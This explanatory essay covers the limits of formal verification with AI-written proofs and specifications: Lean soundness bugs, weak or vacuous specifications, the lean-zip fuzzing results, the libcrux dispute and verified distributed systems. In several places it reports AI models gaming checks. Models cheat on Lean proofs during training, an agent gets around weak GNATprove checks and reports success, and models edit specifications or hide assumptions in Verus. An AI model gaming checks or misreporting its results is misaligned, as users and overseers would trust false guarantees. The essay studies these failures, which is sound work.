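Lean4lean aims to prove the first theorem, but the proof is incomplete. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post by two practitioners, Max and Thomas, reports that inductive types, particularly nested ones, are among the last areas left to formalize. The kernel failed in these areas in July. A completed proof should rule out that class of mistake in lean4lean, because the missing type check would leave a step that nobody could prove. Until then, lean4lean is mainly a second implementation of the kernel that shares much of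 the first one's design.

Candle, which Kumar helped write, is further along. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, the language with the verified compiler. Its developers proved that every theorem it accepts is true under the standard meaning of higher-order logic, and the proof extends to the machine code. The proof assumes that set theory provides a large enough collection of sets. Candle cannot check Lean proofs, which use a different logic, so it doesn't help projects that use Lean. The Lean bug is real, but according to Max and Thomas, Kumar published the Collatz "disproof" partly to launch a company that uses Candle.

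Max and Thomas disagree about how much danger remains, and have bet $256 on it. Max expects that within a year, someone will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of an important result that passes comparator and takes experts at least 48 hours to see through. He points out that laboratories have strong incentives to train models on Lean proofs, and that this training tends to make models cheat. He wonders whether some of the soundness bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers came from models cheating during training, though he offers no evidence.

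Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks experts would spot an exploit quickly. They can write programs that inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit would have to pass every check. The Collatz proof failed one such check. When someone writes its invalid declaration as ordinary source code, Lean's front end reports an error before the kernel is involved. His argument is strongest for short proofs. He worries about exploits inside very large ones, noting that language models can easily produce 100 million lines of code.

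## Whether an AI-written specification says what was meant

Even a kernel without bugs would show only that a program meets its specification as written. No prover can check whether the specification matches what somebody wanted, because a prover relates formulas to each other and an intention is not a formula. Someone could translate a written request into logic and have a prover compare the result with the specification, but the translation would need checking too.

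Mathematicians had the same difficulty in autumn 2026. OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the written proof, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch is therefore probably harmless, but Lean could not detect it.

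Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The result concerns all possible texts, just as Rice's theorem concerns all possible programs. It rules out an algorithm that translates every text faithfully, but a particular paragraph may still have an obvious and correct translation.

### Strong, weak, infeasible and vacuous specifications

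Although a prover cannot compare a specification with an intention, it can help to find out how much the specification leaves open. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, classify specifications by the outputs they allow. Call an input valid if it satisfies the precondition P. With the postcondition Q, the set of allowed outputs for a valid input x is

A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

The specification is then

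- strong if there is at least one valid input and A(x) has exactly one member for every valid x;
- weak if A(x) has more than one member for some valid x;
- infeasible if A(x) is empty for some valid x;
- vacuous if there are no valid inputs.

These definitions assume that programs are deterministic, so they don't apply to programs that choose their output at random.

The function `upper_bound` has a weak specification. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as every element in the list. Given the list −3, −1, the function returns 0, because `ub` starts at 0 and no element is larger. The postcondition allows any integer from −1, the true maximum, to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. Verus would therefore accept a function that ignored its input and always returned the largest integer.

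This may not be a fault, since the name suggests that any upper bound will do. But if the developer wanted the maximum, both the code and the specification are wrong, and Verus still reports success because the code meets the specification.

To demand the maximum, the developer can add a line to the postcondition that requires the result to be an element of the list:

```rust
exists|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() && a[i] == ub
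```

Now −1 is the only result allowed for −3, −1, and Verus correctly rejects the code. But the precondition still permits an empty vector, which has no elements for the function to return. The new specification is infeasible, so no function that always terminates can meet it. The developer could require a non-empty vector, let the function report that there is no maximum, or pick a result for the empty case. Each choice makes the specification strong, but choosing the right one requires knowing what the callers need.

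An infeasible specification usually becomes apparent when every proof attempt fails. It is more dangerous on a function that the verifier assumes is correct without proof. If the specification implies that every vector has an element, then after a call with an empty vector the verifier would assume a contradiction, from which it could prove anything about the rest of the caller.

A specification is vacuous if its precondition can never be met. The claim P(x) → Q(x, f(x)) is true whenever P(x) is false, so an impossible precondition makes any postcondition provable. This can happen by accident when conditions that are each reasonable conflict. For example, a function might require a strictly increasing list of whole numbers from 1 to 10 with at least 11 elements. No such list exists, so a verifier could confirm both that the function returns 0 and that it returns 1. A verified program that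 called this function would fail its own check because it could never establish the precondition, but if the function has no such callers, nobody gets this warning.

### Certificates for strength and weakness

Silva and colleagues' tool DafnyCert tries to show which kind of specification a Dafny method has and produces a certificate that others can check.

For a strong specification, the certificate is a harness, a small method that calls the original twice with equal inputs and claims that the results are equal. A simplified harness for a method `Max` might look like this:

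```dafny
method Max_check(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (m: int, n: int)
    requires |a| > 0 && |b| > 0
    requires a == b
    ensures m == n
{
    m := Max(a);
    n := Max(b);
}
```

Dafny uses only the contract of `Max`, so it can assume only that m and n both satisfy the postcondition for the same list. If the postcondition requires the maximum, this is enough to prove m = n. Since m is an element of the list and n is at least as large as every element, m ≤ n, and n ≤ m by the same argument. With the postcondition of `upper_bound`, m could be 7 and n could be 700, so the harness would fail.

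The harness by itself would also accept infeasible and vacuous specifications. If a specification allows no output for an input, it cannot allow two different ones. The certificate must therefore include a program that Dafny verifies against the specification, which shows that every valid input has at least one allowed output. To detect an impossible precondition, the validator adds the claim `false` at the end of the harness. If Dafny can prove it, the assumptions contradict each other and the validator rejects the certificate. Dafny may miss a contradiction, so this check doesn't catch every vacuous specification.

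A certificate of weakness contains a second program that Dafny verifies against the same specification as the original, and a valid input on which the two programs return different results. In one example, a method should compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The specification was labelled strong in the benchmark it came from.

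A separate validator checks each certificate. It regenerates everything except the parts that the certificate's author may fill in, rejects any bypass in those parts, and runs Dafny again. The result depends on trusting Dafny and the validator, but not the certificate's author. Certificates of weakness also require trusting Dafny's compiler, because the validator has to run both programs.

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and it certified 3,570 (91.3%) automatically. They completed four of the remaining 340 by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which produced valid certificates for all of them for about $90. Of the 3,910 specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak.

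DafnyCert missed some weak specifications because it could not find a suitable input or a second program that behaved differently. The strong specifications it missed mostly needed proofs by induction, which Dafny does not find without help. More computing time would probably not have fixed this, since those harnesses failed after a median of 3.7 seconds.

The certificates contradict the benchmarks' labels for 638 methods (16.3%). In the Dafny-Synthesis benchmark, where people assigned the labels, the certificates contradict 20 of 218. In 19 of these cases, the specification allows several outputs, but a person had judged it strong.

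The other benchmark, VeriEquivBench, has worse labels. It labels whole files, so the fairest comparison uses files with a single method. Of the 359 specifications labelled strong in those files, 252 (70.2%) are weak. This is because the label records which step produced a specification. The benchmark's makers had a model write one specification per problem that was meant to be strong, and later a second one that counted as weak. Silva and colleagues examined ten specifications labelled weak but certified strong. In five cases, the supposedly strong counterpart had no postcondition.

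All these methods are short and self-contained. Silva and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to industrial code, where methods share more memory and depend on other modules.

### A strong specification can be wrong

If someone asks for the largest element of a list and the specification describes the smallest, DafnyCert will certify the specification as strong because it allows exactly one output for each input. In a real case from Dafny-Synthesis, human annotators had labelled a specification weak, but DafnyCert certified it as strong. On inspection, the specification did determine a unique result, but not the one in the task description.

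Conversely, some good specifications are weak on purpose. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, give the example of a binary search that returns the position of a value in a sorted array. In the array 1, 4, 4, 6, the value 4 occurs at positions 1 and 2, and the specification allows either. Requiring the first occurrence would make the specification strong but might slow the search for no benefit.

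Many security specifications are far more permissive. For example, РБК-Украина reports that Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries establish only that certain entry points don't cause failures under stated conditions. An image decoder could meet such a requirement and still return the wrong picture. This kind of specification may still be the right one for someone worried about attackers taking over a machine.

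The 3,323 weak specifications are therefore not necessarily errors. A certificate of weakness shows that a specification leaves a choice open, and a person has to decide whether it should. Answering a concrete question, such as whether 0 is an acceptable number of extra rungs for a particular ladder, is much easier than judging whether a formula with several nested conditions is right.

### Mutation testing

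DafnyCert finds its alternative programs through mutation testing. It makes small changes to a program and checks whether the verifier rejects each changed version, called a mutant. If a mutant still passes, the specification may be too weak.

Three mutants of `upper_bound` illustrate the possible outcomes. If the developer changes the comparison `a[i] > ub` to `a[i] < ub`, the invariant fails and Verus rejects the mutant. If `ub` starts at 1 instead of 0, the mutant passes verification but returns 1 for the list −3, −1, which exposes the weakness in the specification. If `>` becomes `>=`, the mutant also passes, but the only difference is that it sometimes replaces `ub` with an equal number, so it always returns the same result as the original and reveals nothing about the specification.

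MutDafny, which DafnyCert builds on, can make 40 kinds of change to a program and reports the mutants that still pass verification. Silva and colleagues point out that many of these are equivalent to the original, so someone has to check them by hand. DafnyCert avoids the manual check by running each surviving mutant on up to 200 inputs and looking for a result that differs from the original's.

Without such a check, the share of mutants that the verifier rejects is a poor measure of a specification's strength. On 324 methods for which DafnyCert found no certificate, Silva and colleagues classified a specification as strong only if the verifier rejected every mutant. The correlation with the true classification was 0.10, barely better than chance. Equivalent mutants survived for 61 of the 72 strong specifications, and the verifier rejected every mutant for 21 weak ones. A more lenient threshold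 would have raised the correlation to 0.70, but the team could find that threshold only because it already knew the true classifications.

Simple mutants are enough to expose many weak specifications. In a sample of 491 methods from VeriEquivBench, the search found 404 weak specifications. For 73% of these, replacing the entire method body with default values was enough, so a program that did none of the work would still satisfy the specification.

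IronSpec, a tool published in 2024, mutates the specification instead of the program and combines this with sanity checks and proofs. For example, suppose someone adds "the result is at least 0" to the postcondition of `upper_bound`. The code meets this stronger requirement because `ub` starts at 0 and never decreases. The developer then has to ask whether this behaviour was intentional, and may notice the problem with negative lists. Silva and colleagues report that IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. Experts wrote these systems, so language models are not the only source of weak specifications.

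### Tests that check the specification

Tests can also expose a bad specification, if a verifier checks them against the contract instead of running the code. Faria and colleagues put ordinary test cases in Dafny files as assertions. For `upper_bound`, a test might call the function on 3, −1, 7 and assert that the result is 7. The test would pass if run, because the code does return 7. But a verifier that uses only the contract cannot prove the assertion, since the contract also allows 700.

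The same method works for the binary search. A careless postcondition might require only that, if the returned position is inside the array, it holds the element the caller wanted. That would allow 17 as an answer for an array of four elements, and the tests would fail. A test can also record that a choice is deliberate by asserting that the result for 4 is "1 or 2".

Faria and colleagues removed the specifications and proof annotations from 110 Dafny programs and had language models write them again from the code, comments and tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together succeeded on about 51% at the first attempt and on 98.2% after up to eight rounds of repair using Dafny's error messages. Proof annotations caused a disproportionate share of the difficulty. However, the models could adjust a specification to fit the particular tests they saw, so hidden tests would provide stronger evidence.

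Verus-SpecGym is a 2026 benchmark in which agents write specifications for Verus that are checked against human-written test cases. It extends a framework that uses wrong outputs as well as correct ones. For example, an evaluator can change the test "3, −1, 7 gives 7" into the false case "3, −1, 7 gives 8". A specification of the maximum should accept the original and reject the altered case, whereas the specification of `upper_bound` accepts both. Silva and colleagues object that verification projects often have no test suite and that existing suites are not guaranteed to be complete.

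Tests can also be wrong. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) look for programming tasks whose tests contradict the written description, because a coding agent given such a task may cheat to make the tests pass. One agent reads the description and the existing code, without access to the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another agent translates the tests. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks a proof that no program can both satisfy the specification and pass the tests.

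GPT-5.6 Sol produced such a proof in 51.1% of cases on tasks whose tests the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The system reported a conflict in 6.0% of cases on the same tasks with their original tests. In a manual audit of 60 certificates, 52 were judged faithful to the task. In the other eight, Lean had correctly proved a contradiction between two texts, but at least one text or the link between them misrepresented the task. Biyani and Dvijotham state that the proof doesn't establish faithfulness.

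### Translation back into prose

Someone who doesn't read formal logic can ask for an English translation of a specification and compare it with the original request. The postcondition of `upper_bound` translates faithfully as "no element of the list exceeds the result". A careful reader might notice that 700 would also fit, but a hurried one could easily take this as a description of the maximum.

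A language model can make the same mistake when translating a formula into English. If it has seen the original request for "the largest number in the list", it may repeat that description even when the formula means something else, which hides the fault. Giving the model only the formula makes this less likely. It also helps if the translation covers unusual cases, such as the empty list, because a short English sentence is most likely to leave those unspecified.

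Clover, a system from 2024, combines language models with a verifier to check that the code, the formal specification and the description agree with one another. This check can find contradictions, but it is less useful when all three contain the same misreading, which is quite possible if one model wrote them.

### Proving that a specification is faulty

A faulty specification causes particular trouble in a benchmark, because an agent that cannot do the impossible appears to have failed. Ye and colleagues therefore gave the agents in Vero a way to prove that the fault lies with the benchmark. Each specification in Vero is a statement S about a whole set of functions, so Lean can treat those functions as an unknown. An agent can submit a proof of

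¬∃ f. S(f)

which means that no implementation f meets S. It can also prove that the reference implementation breaks a specification. For the infeasible version of `upper_bound`, the argument is short: any implementation would have to return an element of the empty vector, and there is none.

The benchmark's makers had manually reviewed every translated definition and specification, but proofs of this kind still exposed several errors they had missed. Some of the proofs also supplied counterexamples that helped correct the errors. A formal proof is also safer than an agent's opinion that a task is impossible, which can be as wrong as the claim about two leaders in one election term.

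This method cannot detect a specification that requires too little. Every correct program meets a specification that is merely too weak, so the agent cannot prove that the specification is impossible to meet and has no incentive to try.

### How often models get specifications wrong

There is no single error rate for model-written specifications because researchers count different things on different tasks. The table gives four measurements from papers published in 2026.

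| Source | Authors of the specifications | Fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues, Dafny-Synthesis | GPT-4 and PaLM-2 | The specification allows several outputs | 51 of 218 (23%) |
| Silva and colleagues, VeriEquivBench files with one method | A model that was supposed to write strong specifications | The specification allows several outputs | 252 of 359 (70%) |
| Biyani and Dvijotham | Frontier models of 2026 | Auditors did not judge the certificate faithful | 8 of 60 (13%) |
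| Faria and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 | No version passed both Dafny and the visible tests | 2 of 110 (2%) |

The 70% figure probably overstates how often that model failed. Silva and colleagues had to leave out methods that Dafny could not verify, which favours weak specifications because a program is easier to verify when its specification requires little. Some of the problems may also have several right answers.

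The 23% figure comes from models that are now several generations old. It excludes specifications that the benchmark's annotators labelled wrong because the program was unrelated to the task, so the original share of faulty specifications was higher.

The 13% figure is the most relevant to current models, because the auditors compared the formal text with the intended meaning. But they checked only 60 certificates, so even if the sample was representative, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 24%. The 2% figure is low partly because the models could see the code and keep trying until the tests passed. It is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do with only a written request.

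All four figures come from small tasks or individual functions. Errors are probably more common in the specification of a whole system, where the requirements interact, but these studies did not measure that.

### The dispute over who should write specifications

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification mainstream, because the difficulty of writing proofs has held it back. Inc. Russia reports that an AI-based tool carried out a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas similar work had taken three specialists five months. If people had to write every specification themselves, the shortage of experts would limit verification almost as much as before.

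Models that write specifications have also found real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* presents cases from real projects in which a formal specification distinguishes the buggy code from the corrected version but the project's tests do not. The developers had already fixed these bugs, so the cases don't show that someone would have thought of the right specification beforehand.

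The warning from Andronick and Klein of Proofcraft about a false sense of security deserves attention because both worked on the proof of seL4, although their company also has a commercial interest in expert verification. That false sense of security could easily arise when a model writes the specification for a function that finds the maximum of a list. A person writing it would soon have to decide what to do with an empty list. A model may make that decision without mentioning it, and the developer who sees the message "verified" never learns that there was a decision to make.

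Experience with TLA+ supports this concern. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* is by a TLA+ expert who had earlier praised AI as a "force multiplier" for people who already know the language. About 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and the expert finds that the ones beginners produce with AI are not good. This is one expert's impression, based on a case study, but it suggests that AI helps most when users could have spotted the mistakes themselves.

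A prover doesn't make up for the missing expertise. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security code that an AI agent wrote and the verifier GNATprove checked. GNATprove missed some defects, which the developers resolved through tests with published correct answers, attempts to exchange data with other implementations, or human review of the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to get around them and reported success.

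People also make mistakes when they write specifications by hand, as IronSpec's ten bugs and the errors in Vero show. Careful human review doesn't reliably catch these mistakes, which weakens the case against AI-written specifications. But a human author usually knows what the program is for, while a model has only the text it received. If the same model also writes the program, a misunderstanding can lead to matching errors in both, and a prover would then confirm that the program meets the specification even though both are wrong.

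When an AI-written specification is used to find bugs, a bad one mostly wastes time, because the user can examine each reported bug and discard the false ones. A bad specification is more serious when it is used to certify that a program is correct, because the user may never look again. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, make a similar distinction. They call the AI workflow excellent for finding bugs but say that it does not yet answer "is this code correct?" Anthropic's project carries less of this risk than most because Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, and "does not fail" is harder to misunderstand than a description of what an image decoder should produce.

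## What the proof does not cover when the program runs

A program can fail even when its specification says exactly what its author wanted and a sound checker has accepted the proof. The proof is about a mathematical function f, which the tool derives from the source code, but users run a compiled program on a particular machine. Write r(x) for what that program really returns on input x. The tool proves Q(x, f(x)) for every valid x, whereas the user needs Q(x, r(x)), and that follows only if

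r(x) = f(x) for every x that satisfies P

Tools that verify source code normally assume this equation. For `upper_bound`, it holds only if the Rust compiler translates the loop correctly, the standard library reports the vector's true length, and the operating system and processor keep the vector's contents intact in memory. The string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits found in Lean broke the equation because f gave the empty string and r gave the whole string.

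A postcondition that only relates inputs to outputs can't distinguish two programs that return the same result, even if one needs a thousand times as much memory or takes longer when a bit of a secret key is 1. To check for these differences, someone has to add memory or time to the specification, and the tool needs a model of how the machine uses them.

### The lean-zip experiment

De Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main one is a round trip:

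decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The guarantee holds at every compression level for all data smaller than 1 GiB. De Moura calls the size limit an artifact of the proof, since Claude simply picked a bound large enough to finish it. Lean's slides from June show a newer version in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the data must fit within it.

In *Lean*, a talk given on 30 March, de Moura (2026) summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That claim was too strong even for the compression code, because the theorem still had the 1 GiB limit.

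Two weeks later, kirancodes tested the library, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't stop early if it learned the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. It also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 exploit files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

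The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it, which revealed two bugs. They found no memory errors in the code generated from lean-zip's own source. Much of this is due to Lean's type system rather than the proofs, since modules that have no theorems were also free of memory errors in these runs.

**The heap overflow** was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and the extra 24 hold bookkeeping data. On a 64-bit machine, sizes wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, the sum is

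24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes and then read from the file as if it had reserved 2⁶⁴ − 1. Data that didn't fit in the reserved space overwrote neighbouring memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow if its header gave 2⁶⁴ − 1 as the size of the compressed data.

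Every version of Lean 4 had this bug. Lean fixed it in version 4.29.1 on 14 April (Lean, 2026) and in the older 4.28 line the same day. The runtime now checks the addition and reports that it is out of memory if the check fails.

The denial-of-service vulnerability was in lean-zip itself, in the module that reads ZIP archives. The module took a size from the archive's header and requested that much memory without first comparing that size with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a header that listed several exabytes of content made the program crash, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program checks the header first. The runtime fix doesn't solve this problem, because the module still uses the header's size without checking it.

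No theorem covered the archive module. The round-trip theorem wouldn't have helped, as the commenter akoboldfrying points out in the discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). The theorem covers only data that the compressor produced, but an attacker can send other data. A suitable specification would state that, for every sequence of bytes, the extractor either returns the files or reports an error, and never requests more memory than a stated limit. Even then, the proof would assume that the runtime allocates memory correctly.

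### Whether these were bugs in verified code

Much of the discussion was about the post's title. On Mastodon, regehr (2026), who had fuzzed the verified compiler CompCert about 15 years earlier, praised the post as a case of someone fuzzing formally verified code and finding real problems. Weissenbacher (2026) replied that the problems were in code that nobody had verified. He conceded that the denial of service was arguably a problem in the verified code, but said that a missing specification is a failure of validation (checking that the specification is the right one), not of verification.

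Others consider it fair to look for faults anywhere in the executable, because users can still lose data through a buffer overflow in the runtime.

Neither bug contradicts a theorem, including the round-trip theorem, and Lean's kernel was not at fault. "A bug in verified code" is wrong if it means code that a theorem covers, but fair if it means the library that people would download as "verified", and people could easily take it that way from the slogan in the March talk. The body of the post is more careful than the title. It states that both bugs were outside the part that the proofs cover, and it calls the absence of memory errors in the application code the more remarkable result.

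### The dispute over libcrux

In the same year, two companies argued about a similar boundary in cryptographic software. Cryspen develops libcrux, a Rust library that implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards for key exchange and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. In January 2024, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues described in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* how they had proved their ML-KEM code functionally correct and free of panics, crashes that Rust triggers on an error.

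On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* disclosed vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied for Cryspen a week later. The table lists the six faults Symbolic Software counts, one of which someone else had reported in November 2025.

| Fault | In Cryspen's reply? |
|---|---|
| Wrong cryptographic output on some platforms | Yes |
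| A missing check on public keys, which lets an attacker force a shared secret to zero | No |
| A 32-bit message counter that wraps around to zero, so that encryption reuses a number that must never repeat under the same key | No |
| Signatures that an outsider can change into different valid ones | No |
| A preparation step that the code applies twice to Ed25519 signing keys | Yes |
| A malformed message that crashes the process | No |

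Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", criticises the reply for leaving out four of the six faults. The criticism is weak for the last fault, because Symbolic Software added it to its disclosure only on 7 March. It is stronger for the public-key check and the counter, which Symbolic Software considers the most dangerous of the six.

Bhargavan's (2026) reply in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* mostly concerns where the guarantees end. Libcrux takes its older algorithms from HACL*, a library verified in F*. A research tool converts that code to Rust, and developers add unverified Rust interfaces by hand. For newer algorithms such as ML-KEM, developers write Rust directly and verify many of the core modules by translating them to F*. Users must also trust the Rust compiler, the translation tool, F* itself, the system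 libraries and the special processor instructions that make the code fast.

Bhargavan acknowledges two bugs and says both were outside the verified code. The first was his own mistake in the fallback code for a processor instruction. His tests never ran the fallback because his Arm machines had the instruction. The second was in a wrapper around HACL* code. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he writes. He also warns that the library is still a pre-release and asks people to consult its developers before using it.

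He supports his case with the record of HACL*, which has been in use for nine years. It has 245,000 lines of verified F* and only 1,800 lines of supporting C, yet most of the bugs users found were in the C. The developers twice found errors in the specifications. This is the developers' own account, but it fits what happened with lean-zip.

Symbolic Software answered with three errors inside the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The easiest to check is in decompression, which turns a d-bit number y into an approximation of a larger one. The standard defines the result as 3329·y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round with whole-number division, one adds half the divisor first:

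⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The F* specification adds 1664 instead, which is the right constant for compression. With d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 832 rather than 0. Symbolic Software claims the specification is wrong for every input at all five values of d it lists. This is slightly overstated, since both formulas give 0 for d = 11 and y = 0.

The second error is a missing conversion between the two ways ML-KEM represents polynomials. The encryption specification adds a polynomial in one form to polynomials in the other, which gives a meaningless result. The third error is a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, fit into a single bit.

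F* would have rejected the false lemma if it had checked it. But according to Symbolic Software, the build system by default accepts the claims in slow modules without proof, and no automated job in the repository turned on the full check. The project's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness. Bhargavan says all the code must be reverified before the developers merge any change. The two accounts conflict, and the build settings Symbolic Software quotes support its account for the modules it names.

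The Rust code was correct in both cases where the specification was wrong, so users were not running faulty decompression or encryption. Bhargavan's claim about bugs in the verified code may therefore still be true if it concerns how the program behaves. The specification errors do undermine the claim that a proof connects this code to the standard.

Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes, accused it of bad faith and later merged the same fixes under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan doesn't discuss this in his statement, but he asks reviewers to work constructively with the developers and says that Cryspen has started making its documentation more precise. Both companies have something to gain, since Symbolic Software performs cryptographic audits and Cryspen sells high-assurance software.

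*Verification Theatre*, a preprint by Kobeissi (2026), is Symbolic Software's fullest account. It lists thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs, so even by the critics' count most were outside the verified boundary. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. One of the four came from an unproved contract. The ML-DSA proofs take descriptions of Intel's AVX2 instructions as axioms, and an incorrect specification of multiplication makes those proofs unsound. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ in how well they document the boundary and whether they run their proofs automatically.

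Neither side claims that libcrux has proved timing guarantees for its compiled code. Its developers use a static analysis that forbids operations such as branching on a secret or dividing secret numbers. Bhargavan says in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that this work exposed KyberSlash, a timing vulnerability in other implementations of the same algorithm. But the analysis covers the Rust source, and a compiler can turn branch-free code into code that branches on a secret.

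### An earlier study of three distributed systems

The most systematic evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The team examined IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Coq, all of which keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and file system while the servers ran, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs and reported them to the developers.

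| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | Verdi cut off its old snapshot on disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build script reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

Five of the eleven interface bugs involved communication, three involved files and three involved resource limits. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. Chapar, for example, assumed a reliable network but sent its updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Its developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as they modeled it, which is correct but doesn't help anyone running the server.

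One crash came from code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function builds a list of the log entries that another server has missed, and each recursive call uses stack memory. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed. The function's definition was correct, but the proof did not cover stack memory.

Because of the build-script bug, verification accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". The prover crashed because IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries. Dafny then printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed, but the script stopped reading after the summary. None of the bugs in the tools was in the parts that reason about proofs.

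The team demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines so that the server no longer filtered out repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification allowed this but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness doesn't require each request to take effect exactly once.

Fonseca and colleagues searched three verified research prototypes for more than eight months and found no mistakes in their distributed protocols, which are hard to implement. Among 555 bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 concerned protocols. The team cautions against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. But the pattern matches lean-zip and HACL*. The proofs seem to have eliminated the difficult errors in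 the parts they covered, and most of the remaining bugs were in the surrounding code.

### Narrowing the gap

A verified compiler, such as CompCert or the one that Nezamabadi and colleagues built for Dafny, comes with a theorem that replaces part of the assumption that the running program behaves like the verified source code. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that tested eleven C compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. According to kirancodes, the study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. The theorem also depends on a model of the processor. Silva and colleagues mention that CompCert's model of PowerPC did not limit the width of a number stored inside an instruction, so it allowed instructions that a real processor cannot represent.

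Runtime checks can enforce an assumption at the boundary between verified code and its environment. A single comparison of the header with the file size would have stopped the malicious archive in lean-zip, and a checked addition would have stopped the message counter in hpke-rs, a separate Cryspen library, from wrapping around. In the discussion of lean-zip, a commenter called ajaystream suggests that tools should generate such checks from the proof's assumptions, so that operators can see when those assumptions no longer hold. Such a check usually turns a wrong result into an error or a crash. This is worthwhile for a cryptographic library, but it is still a failure for a server that has to stay available. A program also can't easily check that its own timing reveals nothing or that its processor works correctly.

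Fuzzing after the proof finds mistaken assumptions that nobody thought to check. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK that tests the interface code without the verified part, for instance by duplicating messages or interrupting a write to disk. It detects 13 of their 16 bugs but misses the stack overflow. They designed it knowing those bugs, so it would probably find a smaller share of unknown ones. Fuzzing also covers only the platforms it runs on, and libcrux's regular tests run only on a few common ones. A fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect a signature that outsiders can alter or a calculation whose running time depends on a key.

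## Certifying and auditing a verification result

A program marked "verified" usually comes from the party that wants others to accept it. The producer may have made a mistake, or the model that wrote the proof may have bypassed a check. An independent auditor repeats the verification, trusting the producer as little as possible, and records the assumptions they still had to make.

How far to trust a proof depends on its author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the code has bugs. It calls an attempt malicious if the code is designed to mislead the user or exploit a fault, and it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in this group. The precaution is sensible, because models did edit specifications and hide assumptions in Verus. It may still be stricter than experience requires, since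 Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

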